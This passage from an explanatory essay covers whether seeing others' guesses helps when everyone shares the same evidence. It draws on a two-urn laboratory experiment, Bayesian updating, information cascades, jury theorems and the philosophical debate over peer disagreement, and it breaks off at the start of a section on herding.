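# Does Seeing Others' Choices Help When Everyone Already Has the Same Evidence?

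## The setting: shared evidence and visible choices

In economics, social learning means revising one's beliefs after observing other people's choices, the outcomes of those choices, or what people say. A diner learns this way by picking the fuller of two unfamiliar restaurants on the assumption that the other diners know something about the food. Most of the theory concerns people who each have a little evidence that nobody else can see. In the setting considered here, everyone in a group has the same evidence, and each member has to work out some fact from it. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, ran a laboratory game of this type and found that players who could see each other's choices did better than players who saw the evidence alone. We would not expect this, since the other players' choices rest on evidence that everyone already has.

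### The two-urn game

A fair coin flip determines which of two urns is used. The "red" urn holds six red balls and four green ones, and the "green" urn holds six green and four red. The players do not learn which urn is in use, and it stays the same for the whole game. Eight people play together for twenty rounds. In each round, every player first guesses the urn's majority colour and then receives one random draw from it. Each ball goes back before the next draw, so every draw has a 60 percent chance of matching the urn's majority colour, regardless of earlier draws.

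A *signal* is a piece of evidence about the unknown fact, in this game the colour of one drawn ball. An *action* is a player's guess. A signal is *private* if only the player who received it can see it, and *public* if everyone in the group can. Agranov and colleagues ran several versions of the game, two of which make all signals public. In the signals-only treatment, players see all eight draws at the end of each round and nothing else about the other players. In the signals-and-actions treatment, they also see what every other player guessed in every past round. A table on the screen keeps the whole record, so players don't have to rely on memory.

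At the end of a session, the computer picks one round of one game at random. A player earns $20 if their guess in that round matched the urn and $5 if it did not. Because only one round counts, players gain nothing by guessing red in some rounds and green in others as insurance. The experimenters chose the 60 percent figure so that one ball would be weak evidence and other people's signals and actions would be worth having.

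### Why only the tally matters

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In its odds form, one starts with the odds before any evidence and multiplies them, for each new signal, by how much likelier that signal is under one hypothesis than under the other. The coin makes the starting odds even. A red ball comes up with probability 0.6 from the red urn and 0.4 from the green urn, so each red ball multiplies the odds of the red urn by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Each green ball divides them by 1.5. After *r* red draws and *g* green ones, then,

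odds of the red urn = 1.5^*r* ÷ 1.5^*g* = 1.5^(*r* − *g*).

The probability of the red urn depends only on the number of reds minus the number of greens, not on the order of the draws or their total number. Suppose the first eight draws are five red and three green. The difference is two, so the odds in favor of the red urn are 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, and its probability is 2.25/3.25, about 69 percent.

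Two red balls and no green would give the same 69 percent, and so would 77 red and 75 green, a possible record by the last round. Each green ball cancels a red one, so only the lead matters, and red leads by two in all three cases. This tends to strike people as wrong, because five out of eight looks like a stronger majority than 77 out of 152. Certainty grows quickly with the lead, to about 84 percent for a lead of four and about 96 percent for a lead of eight.

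A player who wants the $20 should therefore guess whichever colour has come up more often, and may guess either colour after a tie. This holds whatever the player's attitude to risk, because with only two possible payments, anyone who prefers more money should maximise the chance of the larger one. Agranov and colleagues call the guess that matches the majority of the signals the *optimal* action. The *correct* action is the guess that matches the urn.

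A player can reason well and still guess wrong, because the draws sometimes favour the wrong urn. Over eight draws, the majority colour matches the urn about 59 percent of the time, the colours tie about 23 percent of the time, and the majority points to the wrong urn about 17 percent of the time. A player who always follows the majority and tosses a coin after ties will be correct 71 percent of the time. This is the Bayesian benchmark for eight signals, the success rate of someone who updates without error. A player who misreads a tally of five red to three green, and so guesses green, will still be correct about 31 percent of the time. A single guess is therefore poor evidence of how well someone reasoned, and differences in reasoning show only over many guesses.

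### What makes an action redundant

Now let a player see the others' guesses as well as the balls. An action is *redundant* when, given the signals, it is statistically independent of the urn. For a player called Ann, this means

P(Ann guesses red | the signals, red urn) = P(Ann guesses red | the signals, green urn).

Once the draws are known, another player's guess is equally likely under either urn, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it doesn't change the odds. Suppose the tally is five red to three green and all seven other players have guessed green. The odds in favor of the red urn are still 2.25 to 1.

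The condition holds because the urn can affect Ann's guess only through the balls. Her attention, her arithmetic and her fondness for the colour green may also affect what she guesses, but none of them varies with the urn. A careless guess is as redundant as a careful one, so long as Ann has seen no balls that the rest of the group has not. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, describes a person's signal as a "sufficient statistic" for her action, meaning that anyone who has the signal can learn nothing further about the state of the world from the action.

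The timing of the two-urn game makes the guesses even more out of date. Players guess before they draw, so the guesses on the screen are always based on fewer balls than the screen shows. In the second round, a player sees eight balls and seven guesses that the others made before anyone had drawn, so those guesses are no better than chance. In the third round, the visible guesses reflect at most eight balls, while the player sees sixteen.

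Redundancy is a relation between an action and what the observer already knows, and the same guess can be valuable to someone who cannot see the balls. Agranov and colleagues worked out how often error-free players would be correct under different rules about what they can see:

| Round | Own draws only | Own draws and others' past guesses | Everyone's draws, with or without guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
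| 2 | 60% | 60% | 71% |
| 3 | 60% | 73% | 79% |
| 6 | 68% | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | 73% | 84% | 96% |
| 20 | 81% | 90% | over 99% |

Others' guesses help a player infer balls she cannot see. In the third round, a player who sees only her own balls has two. If she can also see the others' guesses from the second round, she can work out the one ball each of them had drawn at that point, since an error-free player with a single ball guesses its colour. That gives her seven more balls, nine in all, and raises her chance of being correct from 60 to 73 percent. (The middle column comes from a simulation in which every player makes the best guess in each round, without trying to influence the others, and knows that the others do the same.) When she can see all the balls directly, she learns nothing new from the guesses.

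Philosophers have studied the same structure in jury trials. Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that if jurors vote independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that this requires the votes to have no common cause that comes after the facts of the case. Jurors usually do have one, the evidence they all heard. The facts shape the evidence and the evidence shapes the votes, much as the urn shapes the draws and the draws shape the guesses. Extra voters therefore cannot make up for misleading evidence. A thousand people looking at the same eight balls can do no better, as a group, than the 71 percent that one person can reach by counting them properly.

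### When the signals are private

Most economics research on imitation starts from private signals, where other people's actions are informative and copying them can be sensible. But copying can also waste a lot of information. Suppose people in a version of the urn game guess once each, in a fixed order, after seeing one private ball and all the earlier guesses. Ann draws a red ball and guesses red. Bob also draws red and guesses red. His guess reveals his draw, because a green ball would have left him with a tie, and by convention a tied player guesses the color of his own ball. Carol draws green, but she can infer that Ann and Bob both drew red, so she guesses red. She would also have guessed red with a red ball, so Dan, who goes next, can't tell from her guess what she drew. He is therefore in the same position Carol was in, and he and everyone after him guess red whatever they draw.

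*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named this pattern an information cascade, in which people follow their predecessors regardless of their own private signals. A cascade can settle on the wrong colour even if everyone in the line reasons correctly. When signals are right 60 percent of the time, the chance that it settles on the right colour is 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69 percent. This matches the worked example above because in both cases the cascade begins as soon as the balls that people can infer show a lead of two. From then on the group's common knowledge stops growing, so the hundredth person in line guesses no better than the third.

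Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, described the same problem independently in the same year, with an example that shows how much evidence can go unused. A hundred diners choose in turn between restaurants A and B, with a very slight initial presumption, 51 to 49, in favour of A. Ninety-nine of them have private signals that B is better, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second diner's signal cancels the first one's, so the initial presumption decides the matter and she goes to A. Her choice gives the third diner no new information, so he faces the same problem, and all hundred end up at A. If the second diner had followed her own signal, everyone after her would have chosen B. Banerjee called the harm she does to them the "herd externality".

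Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, found that rational cascades formed among real people, not just ideal reasoners. Their participants predicted in sequence which of two urns their private draws came from and were paid for correct predictions.

When signals are public, copying cannot hide evidence. The 1992 cascade paper compares a line of people who see only their predecessors' actions with a line of people who see their predecessors' signals. In the second line, a person may still follow the majority against her own signal, but her signal joins the common pool, and a long enough run of opposing signals will reverse the group's choice. The two-urn game with public signals works the same way, so any harm or benefit from visible choices in that game must come from how people handle evidence they can already see.

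Views differ on what visible choices do in such a group. The simplest is that they do nothing, because a player who can count the balls doesn't need anyone else's guess. A more hopeful view is that they correct mistakes, since real people miscount or misjudge close tallies, and a group's majority may be wrong less often than one of its members. A more pessimistic view is that they mislead, because players may follow a mistaken majority, treat several guesses based on the same balls as separate pieces of evidence, or get confused by too many figures. Another worry is that players who can copy will stop counting for themselves, until too few people are counting for the guesses to be worth copying.

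## The view that others' choices add nothing

The simplest view, that a player should ignore what the other seven guessed, is also the easiest to defend. The defence is a short argument:

1. The player sees every signal that anyone in the group has seen.
2. The urn affects the other players' guesses only through those signals, so the guesses are redundant and leave the odds unchanged.
3. The player has already worked out, without error, what odds the signals support.
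4. So the player's odds, and the player's best guess, are the same after looking at the guesses as before.

In symbols, with *s* for the signals and *a* for the other players' guesses (their actions),

P(red | *s*, *a*) ÷ P(green | *s*, *a*) = [P(red | *s*) ÷ P(green | *s*)] × [P(*a* | *s*, red) ÷ P(*a* | *s*, green)].

The last bracket equals one because the guesses are redundant, so it drops out.

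This holds even if the players copy one another. Ann may have copied Bob, who copied Carol, but Carol made her first guess before anyone had drawn a ball, and every later guess depends on balls, slips and earlier guesses. However long the chain of copying, the guesses depend on the urn only through the balls, which the player can see.

Suppose the tally is again five red to three green, and all seven others look at it and guess green. If each of them misreads such a tally one time in five, independently of the rest, the chance that all seven do so is about 1 in 78,000. That would surprise even a perfect reasoner, but it is equally unlikely whichever urn is in use, so it is no evidence about the urn, and the probability of red stays at 69 percent. If this round were the paid one, guessing red would be worth $15.38 on average and guessing green $9.62, so joining the seven would cost the player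 nearly $6 on average.

The argument holds however well or badly the other players choose. When signals are private, a player has to know how others choose before she can infer anything from their choices. Agranov and colleagues simulate that case using an assumption they call "arguably a strong rationality requirement", which they don't need when signals are public.

### Peers who share the evidence

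Philosophers study a closely related problem called peer disagreement. A peer is someone who has the same evidence as you and is about as good as you at judging it. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) describes two weather forecasters who study the same data, have equally good records, and reach opposite conclusions about whether it will rain tomorrow. The problem is whether either of them should change her mind on learning what the other thinks.

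Kelly has given two different answers. In a 2005 essay, he doubted that the colleague's opinion gives a forecaster any further reason to expect rain, or not to expect it, once she has all the data the colleague used. His main reason was that she would be counting the same evidence twice, like a shopkeeper who works out the shop's takings by adding the bank deposits to the till receipts. If she had not seen the data, the colleague's forecast would have been a useful substitute for them.

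Kelly allowed that if a generally reasonable colleague looks at the data and expects rain, that is some evidence that the data support rain. But in 2005 he doubted that this should affect a forecaster's opinion about the rain itself.

A second argument from the same essay concerns popularity. Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about whether to take one box or two. Kelly imagined one world where opinion is evenly divided and another where, by chance, everyone who thinks about the puzzle favours one box. The arguments are the same in both worlds. He thought a student who had studied them all should be equally confident in either world, since the student in the unanimous world can see that reasonable people might have gone the other way. Likewise, a player in the urn game can imagine seven green guesses at any time, and imagining them gives her no reason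 to change her mind about the balls. By this argument, seven actual guesses give her no reason to change it either.

If this view is right, a forecaster who judged the data correctly may keep her opinion, and a colleague who misjudged the data should change his.

### The verdict as evidence of a mistake

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, replies with the example of a restaurant bill. Five people agree to add a 20 percent tip and split the total evenly. Two of them, who have been equally accurate in the past, work out each share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Everyone can see the bill, which determines the answer, so the second diner's $45 is as redundant as a guess in the urn game. Christensen nevertheless thinks the first diner should become much less sure of $43, and about as confident in $45.

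Christensen explains that the friend's answer is evidence about the first diner's arithmetic. When two equally reliable people get different results from the same figures, at least one of them has made a mistake, and neither has any reason, apart from the disputed sum itself, to think it was the other. He argues that if seventeen arithmetic experts had all arrived at $45, an ordinary diner who remained as sure as ever of $43 would be irrational, even if $43 happened to be correct.

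In another of his examples, nobody disagrees. A doctor works out a patient's dosage and then learns that someone has given the doctor herself a drug that makes 99 percent of people err at such tasks. The drug has no bearing on which dose is right, just as a guess has no bearing on the urn once the balls are known. The doctor should still get someone to check the figure before she hands over the prescription, even if she is in the 1 percent who don't err, because she cannot tell that she is.

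This also gives Christensen an answer to the argument from popularity. Everyone already knows that they might have made a mistake, so a merely possible disagreement adds no information, but an actual disagreement makes it more probable that a mistake has occurred this time.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a long series of close horse races without learning the official results. Suppose one of them were entitled to be 70 percent confident that she was right each time they disagreed. After enough disagreements, she could conclude that she was the better judge just by comparing her verdicts with her friend's. Elga finds this absurd, and equally absurd when the friends assess a series of claims from shared evidence.

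He therefore defends the *equal weight view*. After a disagreement, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have given, before working on the question, to being right if you disagreed in this way. Between peers that is normally 50 percent. He accepts that, as a result, the independent judgments of 99 peers should far outweigh one's own opinion.

These replies make the charge of double counting look weaker. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* states the reason: when two people share their evidence, the opinion of each counts as evidence that the other has reasoned badly from it. A diner would count the bill twice if she treated her friend's $45 as a second look at it, but not if she used it to check her own sum, because how well she adds is a separate matter from what is on the bill.

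### Kelly's second answer

In the later essay Kelly gives up the claim that a peer's verdict makes no difference, a change he acknowledges in a note. He describes a mathematician who proves a well-known conjecture, correctly recognises that the proof is sound, and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom independently judges it unsound. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for the mathematician to stay practically certain, even though the colleagues are all wrong. People can reason well without being able to tell that they have. Giving the colleagues' verdicts no weight would mean treating it as certain that the mistake is theirs, and the mathematician is not entitled to that certainty.

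Kelly still rejects the equal weight view. Suppose that two peers give a hypothesis probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and that their evidence supports 0.2. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. They should also move to 0.5 if the evidence supported 0.8, so the evidence makes no difference to where they end up, and the peer who read it correctly has to move as far as the one who did not. The result is worse when both err in the same direction. If the evidence supports 0.3 and the peers start at 0.7 and 0.9, they will settle on 0.8, and on the equal weight view that opinion is then reasonable. Kelly doubts that two people can make a bad opinion reasonable just by comparing views.

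His alternative, the *total evidence view*, is that a reasonable opinion depends on both the shared evidence and the peers' judgments of it. Two opposed verdicts of equal strength pull toward 0.5, but the evidence still counts, so the reasonable opinion lies between 0.5 and what the evidence alone supports. As more peers independently reach verdicts, those verdicts count for more and the original evidence for less.

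Kelly argues that Elga's horse races do not refute this, because the total evidence view does not entitle anyone to a fixed 70 percent. Whether a person should think that she or her friend is probably wrong depends partly on the evidence they are arguing about. If one friend really does read the evidence better, and sees in case after case that the other's reasons are poor, she may eventually conclude that they were never peers, which Kelly does not find absurd. Elga holds that comparing verdicts would give her no evidence of her superiority, even if she had judged far better.

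The main question is whether being right about the evidence can make a difference when you can't be sure you are right. I find it hard to see how a player could use Kelly's answer as advice, since someone who has misread a tally usually feels much the same as someone who has read it correctly. Kelly accepts this but denies that it makes the two equally reasonable. The dispute matters less in practice in the urn game than in philosophy, because the balls stay on the screen and a player who disagrees with Ann can recount them.

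The two sides are closer on blatant errors. Suppose the friend at the restaurant announces that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen, Elga and Kelly all think the first diner can more or less dismiss this. Kelly thinks the bill is overwhelming evidence against the friend's answer. Christensen argues that checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and that the friend has evidently not done it. Elga points out that, before doing the sum, the diner would have expected to be right if the friend's answer looked insane to her. A player in the urn game who sees red ahead by thirty balls is in a similar position when one other player guesses green. If red is ahead by only two after 152 draws, she has much less reason to dismiss that guess.

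### The premise about error-free reasoning

Nobody in this debate denies that a perfect reasoner could ignore her peers. Christensen grants that an ideally rational intellect, certain of its own rationality, would have no reason to defer to equally informed people, "no matter how numerous". The dispute is about what everyone else should do. The argument at the start of this section therefore depends on its third step, that the player has made no error in working out the odds from the signals. Without that step, the argument still shows that the guesses are redundant given the signals, but not that the player should ignore them.

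The step is easy to overlook because ordinary probability theory builds it in by giving every logical truth a probability of one. Once the balls are drawn, red's lead after the first eight is a matter of arithmetic, and so is the lead after 152. Someone whose probabilities obeyed the theory's rules would be certain of the lead as soon as she saw the draws, without counting. She would also be certain of every theorem that follows from what she knows. No human meets this requirement, which philosophers call *logical omniscience*.

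A peer's disagreement is a very odd sort of evidence when a person has read the evidence correctly. Christensen notes that it then counts against something many philosophers take to be true a priori, meaning that no observation could bear on it. He gives the example of someone who proves a theorem in logic and realises that the proof might contain a slip. She ought to be a little less than certain of the theorem, but the ideal of logical omniscience, which Christensen himself thinks is correct, forbids any doubt about it. He thinks that admitting one's fallibility may mean departing from that ideal.

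Ian Hacking raised the problem in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). To comply with the theory of personal probability, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than she could win. The theory requires people to act on all the logical implications of what they know, and it makes no allowance for the effort of finding them.

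The urn game has a small version of the same problem. Each participant played ten games of twenty rounds, and only one of those 200 guesses counted for payment. In the second round, counting the eight balls properly raises a player's chance of being correct from 50 to 71 percent. A correct guess paid $15 more than an incorrect one, so the count is worth 21 percent of $15, divided by 200, or about one and a half cents. Agranov and colleagues knew that guessing well takes effort. They decided against paying for the last round alone partly because players might then guess red every time until the end and think only once.

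Hacking proposed relaxing the rule about logical truths so that a person must be certain of one only once she knows it to be a logical truth. Until then she could give it a lower probability and revise that probability as she reasoned, without new evidence. The statistician I. J. Good called probabilities that change in this way *dynamic*. A chess player, for example, can become more confident of winning after analysing a position for ten minutes, though no piece has moved. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* later developed the idea for science. Scientists sometimes become more confident in a theory after discovering that it implies an observation they have known about for years. A logically omniscient scientist would never make such a discovery, since she would have seen the implication from the start.

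Suppose a player in the urn game knows that the tally is five to three but is not sure which colour leads, because she mixes up the colours one time in ten. She counts once and gets five red, so the probability that red leads is 0.9. The probability of the red urn is 69 percent if red leads and 31 percent if green leads, so her probability for the red urn should be 0.9 × 69 + 0.1 × 31, or about 65 percent. She counts again, with any error independent of the first, and gets five red once more. Now the odds that red leads are 81 to 1, and her probability for the red urn rises to within half a point of 69 percent, although nobody has drawn another ball.

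Instead of counting again, the player could look at Ann's guess. If Ann miscounts as often as the player does, independently, and guesses whichever colour she finds ahead, then a red guess from Ann has the same effect as the second count. If Ann guesses green, the player should lower her confidence in the red urn to 50 percent, as Elga's view implies. If all seven others guess green, and their errors are independent, the player should be almost sure that she has mixed up the colours, and should put the red urn at 31 percent. A perfect reasoner who saw the same eight balls and seven guesses would still put it at 69 percent.

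These figures are consistent with the equation at the start of this section, which concerns the probability of the urn given the signals. The player who might have mixed up the colours has only her own count, and other people's guesses add information to it.

### What the view predicts

If the players in Agranov and colleagues' experiment reason perfectly, their guesses should match the Bayesian benchmark in every round of both the signals-only and the signals-and-actions treatments. Whenever the tally is not tied, all eight members of a group should make the same guess. Among players who face the same tally, guesses should not depend on whether most of the others guessed red or green in the previous round.

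Equal accuracy in the two treatments would not show that players reason perfectly, because players who often miscount but ignore each other would also be equally accurate in both, at some level below the Bayesian benchmark. So we cannot tell whether visible choices matter just from people falling short of the benchmark. Evidence that they matter would be a gap between the treatments, such as the one Agranov and colleagues found, or guesses that shift with other people's guesses while the tally stays the same.

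## The view that others' choices correct mistakes

The argument for ignoring other players holds only for someone who never misreads the balls, and players in the urn game misread them fairly often. In the second round, with only eight balls on the screen, about 84 percent of the participants Agranov and colleagues observed made the optimal guess. By the last round a player has up to 152 balls to count, and small leads are hard to spot. When one colour led by fourteen balls or fewer, which Agranov and colleagues call *weak signals*, players who saw the balls but not each other's guesses chose the majority colour about 73 percent of the time.

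The strongest case for looking at other people's guesses rests on these errors. Ann may skip a row of the table, lose count or get bored in the eighth game. Bob may do the same, but probably in a different round. Each guess is then an imperfect reading of the same tally, and seven of them together may be more reliable than the player's own guess.

### Why people misread the same figures differently

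If everyone misread a given tally in the same way, seven guesses would repeat the same mistake. Others' choices can therefore correct mistakes only if people make different errors. The best evidence that they do comes from experiments that ask the same person the same question more than once.

Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, review many of these experiments. When people choose between two gambles of similar value, they reverse their choice on about a quarter of the repeats, even though they can see all the numbers. When one gamble is clearly better, they do so only 2 to 5 percent of the time. A fixed misunderstanding would produce the same answer each time, so at least some of these errors must be random. These errors are most common when the options are close, as in the urn game.

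In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) measured how much of people's error was random in a task that resembles counting balls. Participants saw a series of tilted patterns, each of which was weak evidence for an answer, and had to combine them. The experimenters repeated some trials exactly without telling participants. A person with a bad rule should make the same mistake both times, whereas a person who applies a good rule carelessly will often make it only once. Random error in combining the evidence accounted for about two thirds of the shortfall from optimal performance, more than poor eyesight, slips in responding or bad rules.

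This finding concerns individuals, and applying it to groups requires assuming that different people's errors are unrelated. That seems reasonable for random lapses, since a slip in Ann's arithmetic has no obvious reason to coincide with one in Bob's. The remaining third is less reassuring, because people may well share a bad rule.

A player who doubts her count could count again without looking at anyone else. But Sanborn and colleagues also report that one person's successive errors tend to resemble each other. People who try to tap a key every three seconds, a thousand times, drift slow or fast for long stretches. Most of this evidence comes from estimates, not choices between two answers. If the pattern also holds for counting, a player who recounts will often repeat her mistake, and a guess from someone equally careless will help her more than a second count.

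She may not realise this. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge the average tilt of a set of striped patches. They concluded that people allow for the noise in what they see but overlook the noise they add when combining that information. A player like this would trust her own count too much and make too little use of other people's.

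### What seven readings are worth

Suppose that each player finds the majority colour 73 percent of the time and that the players' errors are independent. Then the majority of seven players is right whenever at least four of them are. There are 35 ways to pick the four who are right, 21 ways to pick five and seven ways to pick six, so the probability is

35 × 0.73⁴ × 0.27³ + 21 × 0.73⁵ × 0.27² + 7 × 0.73⁶ × 0.27 + 0.73⁷ ≈ 0.91.

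A player who copied the majority of the other seven without counting would find the leading colour 91 percent of the time. With five others to copy, she would find it 87 percent of the time, and with three, 82 percent.

How much a player gains from seeing others' guesses depends on how hard the tally is to read. If each player is right 60 percent of the time, the majority of seven is right 71 percent of the time. If each player is right 95 percent of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but the gain is only about five percentage points. Nobody gains if everyone guesses at random. The gain is close to its largest when each player is right 73 percent of the time, so other people's guesses should help most at about the tallies that Agranov and colleagues call weak.

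A player has usually done some counting of her own, and the harder decision is whether to give up her answer. Suppose she counts the balls and finds red ahead. Two of the other players have guessed red and five have guessed green. Everyone, including her, is 73 percent reliable, the tally isn't tied, and before anyone counted, either colour was equally likely to be ahead. Each red reading multiplies the odds that red leads by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each green reading divides them by the same number. There are three red readings and five green ones, so

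odds that red leads = 2.7³ ÷ 2.7⁵ = 1 ÷ 2.7² ≈ 0.14.

The probability that red leads is therefore about 12 percent, so she should switch to green. As with the balls, only the difference between the number of green and red readings matters, and here green is ahead by two.

She is less sure which urn it is. If one colour leads by five to three, the probability of the red urn is about 59 percent based on her count alone, and falls to about 35 percent after she sees the others' guesses. If this round were the paid one, switching to green would earn her more than $4 extra on average.

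A player might reasonably object that she counts better than the others. But she would be right to keep her answer against a net three green guesses only if she were more than 95 percent reliable on tallies this close. Some players may be that good. Agranov and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the participants who saw only balls hardly responded to them, so the 73 percent average combines people who were guessing with people who did much better. If a quarter guess at random, the others must be right about 81 percent of the time. A player who knows she is in this more accurate group, but can't tell which of the other seven are, should raise the probability that red leads from 12 to about 17 percent, so she should still switch.

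The example makes the guesses look more useful than they are, because the guesses on the screen are always one round old. Suppose that red leads by 21 to 19 after five rounds of draws, and that the last eight balls were five red and three green. The tally before those eight balls was 16 to 16. The seven guesses on the screen were made at that point, so even if every player counted perfectly, they give no information about which colour leads now. This matters most for very small leads, which a single round of draws can create or reverse.

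### The jury theorem and its ceiling

The first calculation is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. If jurors are independent and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises toward one as the jury grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such jurors to tosses of a coin that is biased toward the truth. As the jury grows, the share of jurors who are right settles near the reliability of a single juror, which is more than half, so the majority is right.

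In the urn game, being right in this sense means naming the leading colour, not the urn. Dietrich and List worked out a version of the theorem for jurors who share their evidence. Their counterpart of the optimal action is the *ideal* vote, the one that a perfect interpreter of the evidence would cast. They make three assumptions:

1. The facts affect the votes only through the shared evidence.
2. Given the evidence, the votes are independent of one another.
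3. Whatever the evidence is, each juror is more likely than not to cast the ideal vote. The probability may vary with the evidence, and might be 0.95 in a clear case and 0.55 in a confusing one.

From these they prove that, as the jury grows, the probability that the majority casts the ideal vote approaches one. The probability that the majority is correct approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, extra jurors will only make the jury more likely to draw the natural conclusion from the hair.

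One of their examples shows why Condorcet's own version doesn't apply. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty, and you learn that the first ten jurors have all voted "not guilty". You would infer that the evidence in court was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote "not guilty" too. The votes are therefore not independent given the truth, even if no juror has spoken to another.

In the second round of the urn game, the screen shows eight balls. If each player picks the urn the balls favor 73 percent of the time, and guesses at random after a tie, one player will name the correct urn about 60 percent of the time and the majority of seven will name it about 67 percent of the time. Even an enormous group would only reach the Bayesian benchmark of 71 percent, the best anyone could do with the evidence. Seven players thus close more than half the gap between one player and that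 benchmark. These figures are only an illustration, since players read the eight balls somewhat more reliably than 73 percent of the time.

Dietrich and List also conclude that even a unanimous "guilty" vote by ten million jurors may leave room for reasonable doubt. Similarly, suppose that someone who hasn't seen the eight balls hears that 73 percent of a million players guessed red. She can be practically certain that red leads, but she should be only 77 percent confident of the red urn, since that is how often the leading colour after eight balls is the right one. A large majority is very strong evidence about the tally, which is easy to mistake for equally strong evidence about the urn.

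### When errors coincide

Everything so far depends on the errors being independent. But players' errors can be correlated even if they sit at separate screens and never speak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that votes are statistically independent just because voters don't influence each other, as in a secret ballot. Voters may think about the problem in the same way, or all be working in a hot or noisy room. Anything that affects all of them tends to make them wrong at the same time.

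In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four senses in which opinions can be independent, and argue that which one applies depends on how people formed their opinions, including what evidence they all saw. In the urn game, players' opinions are independent in the relevant sense if, given the balls on the screen, one player's misreading does not make another's more likely.

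Others' choices may not correct a player's mistakes if the whole group makes the same ones. Everyone may pay too much attention to the newest draws, so that a late run of green makes green look like the leader when red is still ahead overall. Players may also share a shortcut. One participant told Agranov and colleagues about waiting six turns, picking the colour that had come up most, and keeping to it for the rest of the game unless there was an "obvious discrepancy". If several members of a group do this, they will all be wrong whenever the early leader falls slightly behind.

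Suppose each player is still right 73 percent of the time on average, but one tally in five is confusing. Each player reads a confusing tally correctly only 25 percent of the time and any other tally correctly 85 percent of the time. The majority of seven is then right almost 99 percent of the time on the ordinary tallies, but only 7 percent of the time on the confusing ones, compared with 25 percent for a single player. Overall, it is right about 80 percent of the time. A much larger group would do no better, because it would get nearly all the ordinary tallies right and nearly all the confusing ones wrong.

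| How the errors fall | One player | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 73% | 91% |
| One tally in five misleads most players | 73% | 80% |
| Everyone errs on the same tallies | 73% | 73% |
| Three tallies in ten mislead nine players in ten, and nobody errs on the rest | 73% | 70% |

In the last row, the majority does worse than a single player. When a tally leads nine people in ten to the wrong answer, the majority outvotes the one who gets it right. A player's own success rate is the same in every row, so she could not use it to tell the rows apart.

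Dietrich and List rule out the confusing tallies with their third assumption, that a juror is more likely than not to read any body of evidence properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a general difficulty with assumptions of this kind. Voters' errors are plausibly independent only if we hold fixed everything that could affect all the voters at once, including how misleading the display is. But then most people will be wrong in some cases. So if the circumstances are described in enough detail to make independence believable, it isn't believable that voters are more likely than not to be right in every case.

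A group can partly protect itself from mistakes if its members use different methods. The encyclopedia treats diversity of method as a source of independence, and the participants in the urn game did differ in this way. One added up the red balls and checked whether they were more than half of the total. Another divided each colour's total by the number of draws. These methods give the same answer when applied properly, but they are likely to go wrong in different places. A second opinion is therefore more useful from someone who counts differently than from an equally good counter who uses the same method.

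Copying also makes guesses less independent. If Ann guesses green only because Bob did, the screen shows two guesses, but only Bob's comes from counting the balls. Players can't tell which guesses were copied.

### Three ways to benefit

If players guess better when they can see each other's guesses, it could be because they correct a slip, get a second opinion with little effort, or find a better method.

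A player can correct a mistake when the others' guesses prompt her to recount the balls. Suppose she counts more red balls than green, sees that five others guessed green, counts again and finds that she skipped a row. Her final answer is based on the balls, and the guesses only prompted her to check. If this is what happens, a correct majority should change her mind much more often than a mistaken one, because recounting will usually give her the right answer.

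A player who uses others' choices as a quick second opinion adopts the majority's answer without looking at the balls again. She does this because the answer is probably right and takes a second to read, while a proper count of 152 balls takes far longer and earns her very little money. She will follow a mistaken majority as readily as a correct one if the tally looks equally close to her in both cases. She also depends on other people having counted.

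Learning a better method takes longer, but it should last. One participant said that no strategy could make a difference, whatever balls came up, because each urn had an even chance of being chosen. Someone who believes this might notice that the other players' guesses keep following the colour drawn most often, and work out that the draws matter. She should then keep guessing better in later games, with different partners, and even after the experimenters hide the guesses. The other two benefits would end once the guesses were hidden.

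The same person can use the guesses in more than one way. After the game, one participant wrote that, when unsure and rushed, they looked at the other guesses and either picked the same colour or checked that everyone was following the same pattern. Others said that the guesses mainly made them feel more confident, which on its own would not change any answers. All three benefits predict a higher success rate among players who see guesses, so telling them apart takes evidence on what players do when the majority is wrong and how well they do once the guesses are gone.

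## The view that others' choices mislead

Copying spreads wrong answers as easily as right ones. If there are more red balls than green, but Ann miscounts and guesses green and two other players copy her, the screen shows three green guesses. A fourth player who hasn't counted carefully may take them for three separate counts and guess green too, which makes green look even safer to the next person. Agranov and colleagues note that earlier research on such mistakes gave reason to expect that players who see each other's guesses would do worse than players who see only the balls.

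### Herding on public signals

In a herd, people make the same choice because they follow one another. A herd would form in the two-urn game if players counted one another's guesses as if they were balls drawn from the urn.

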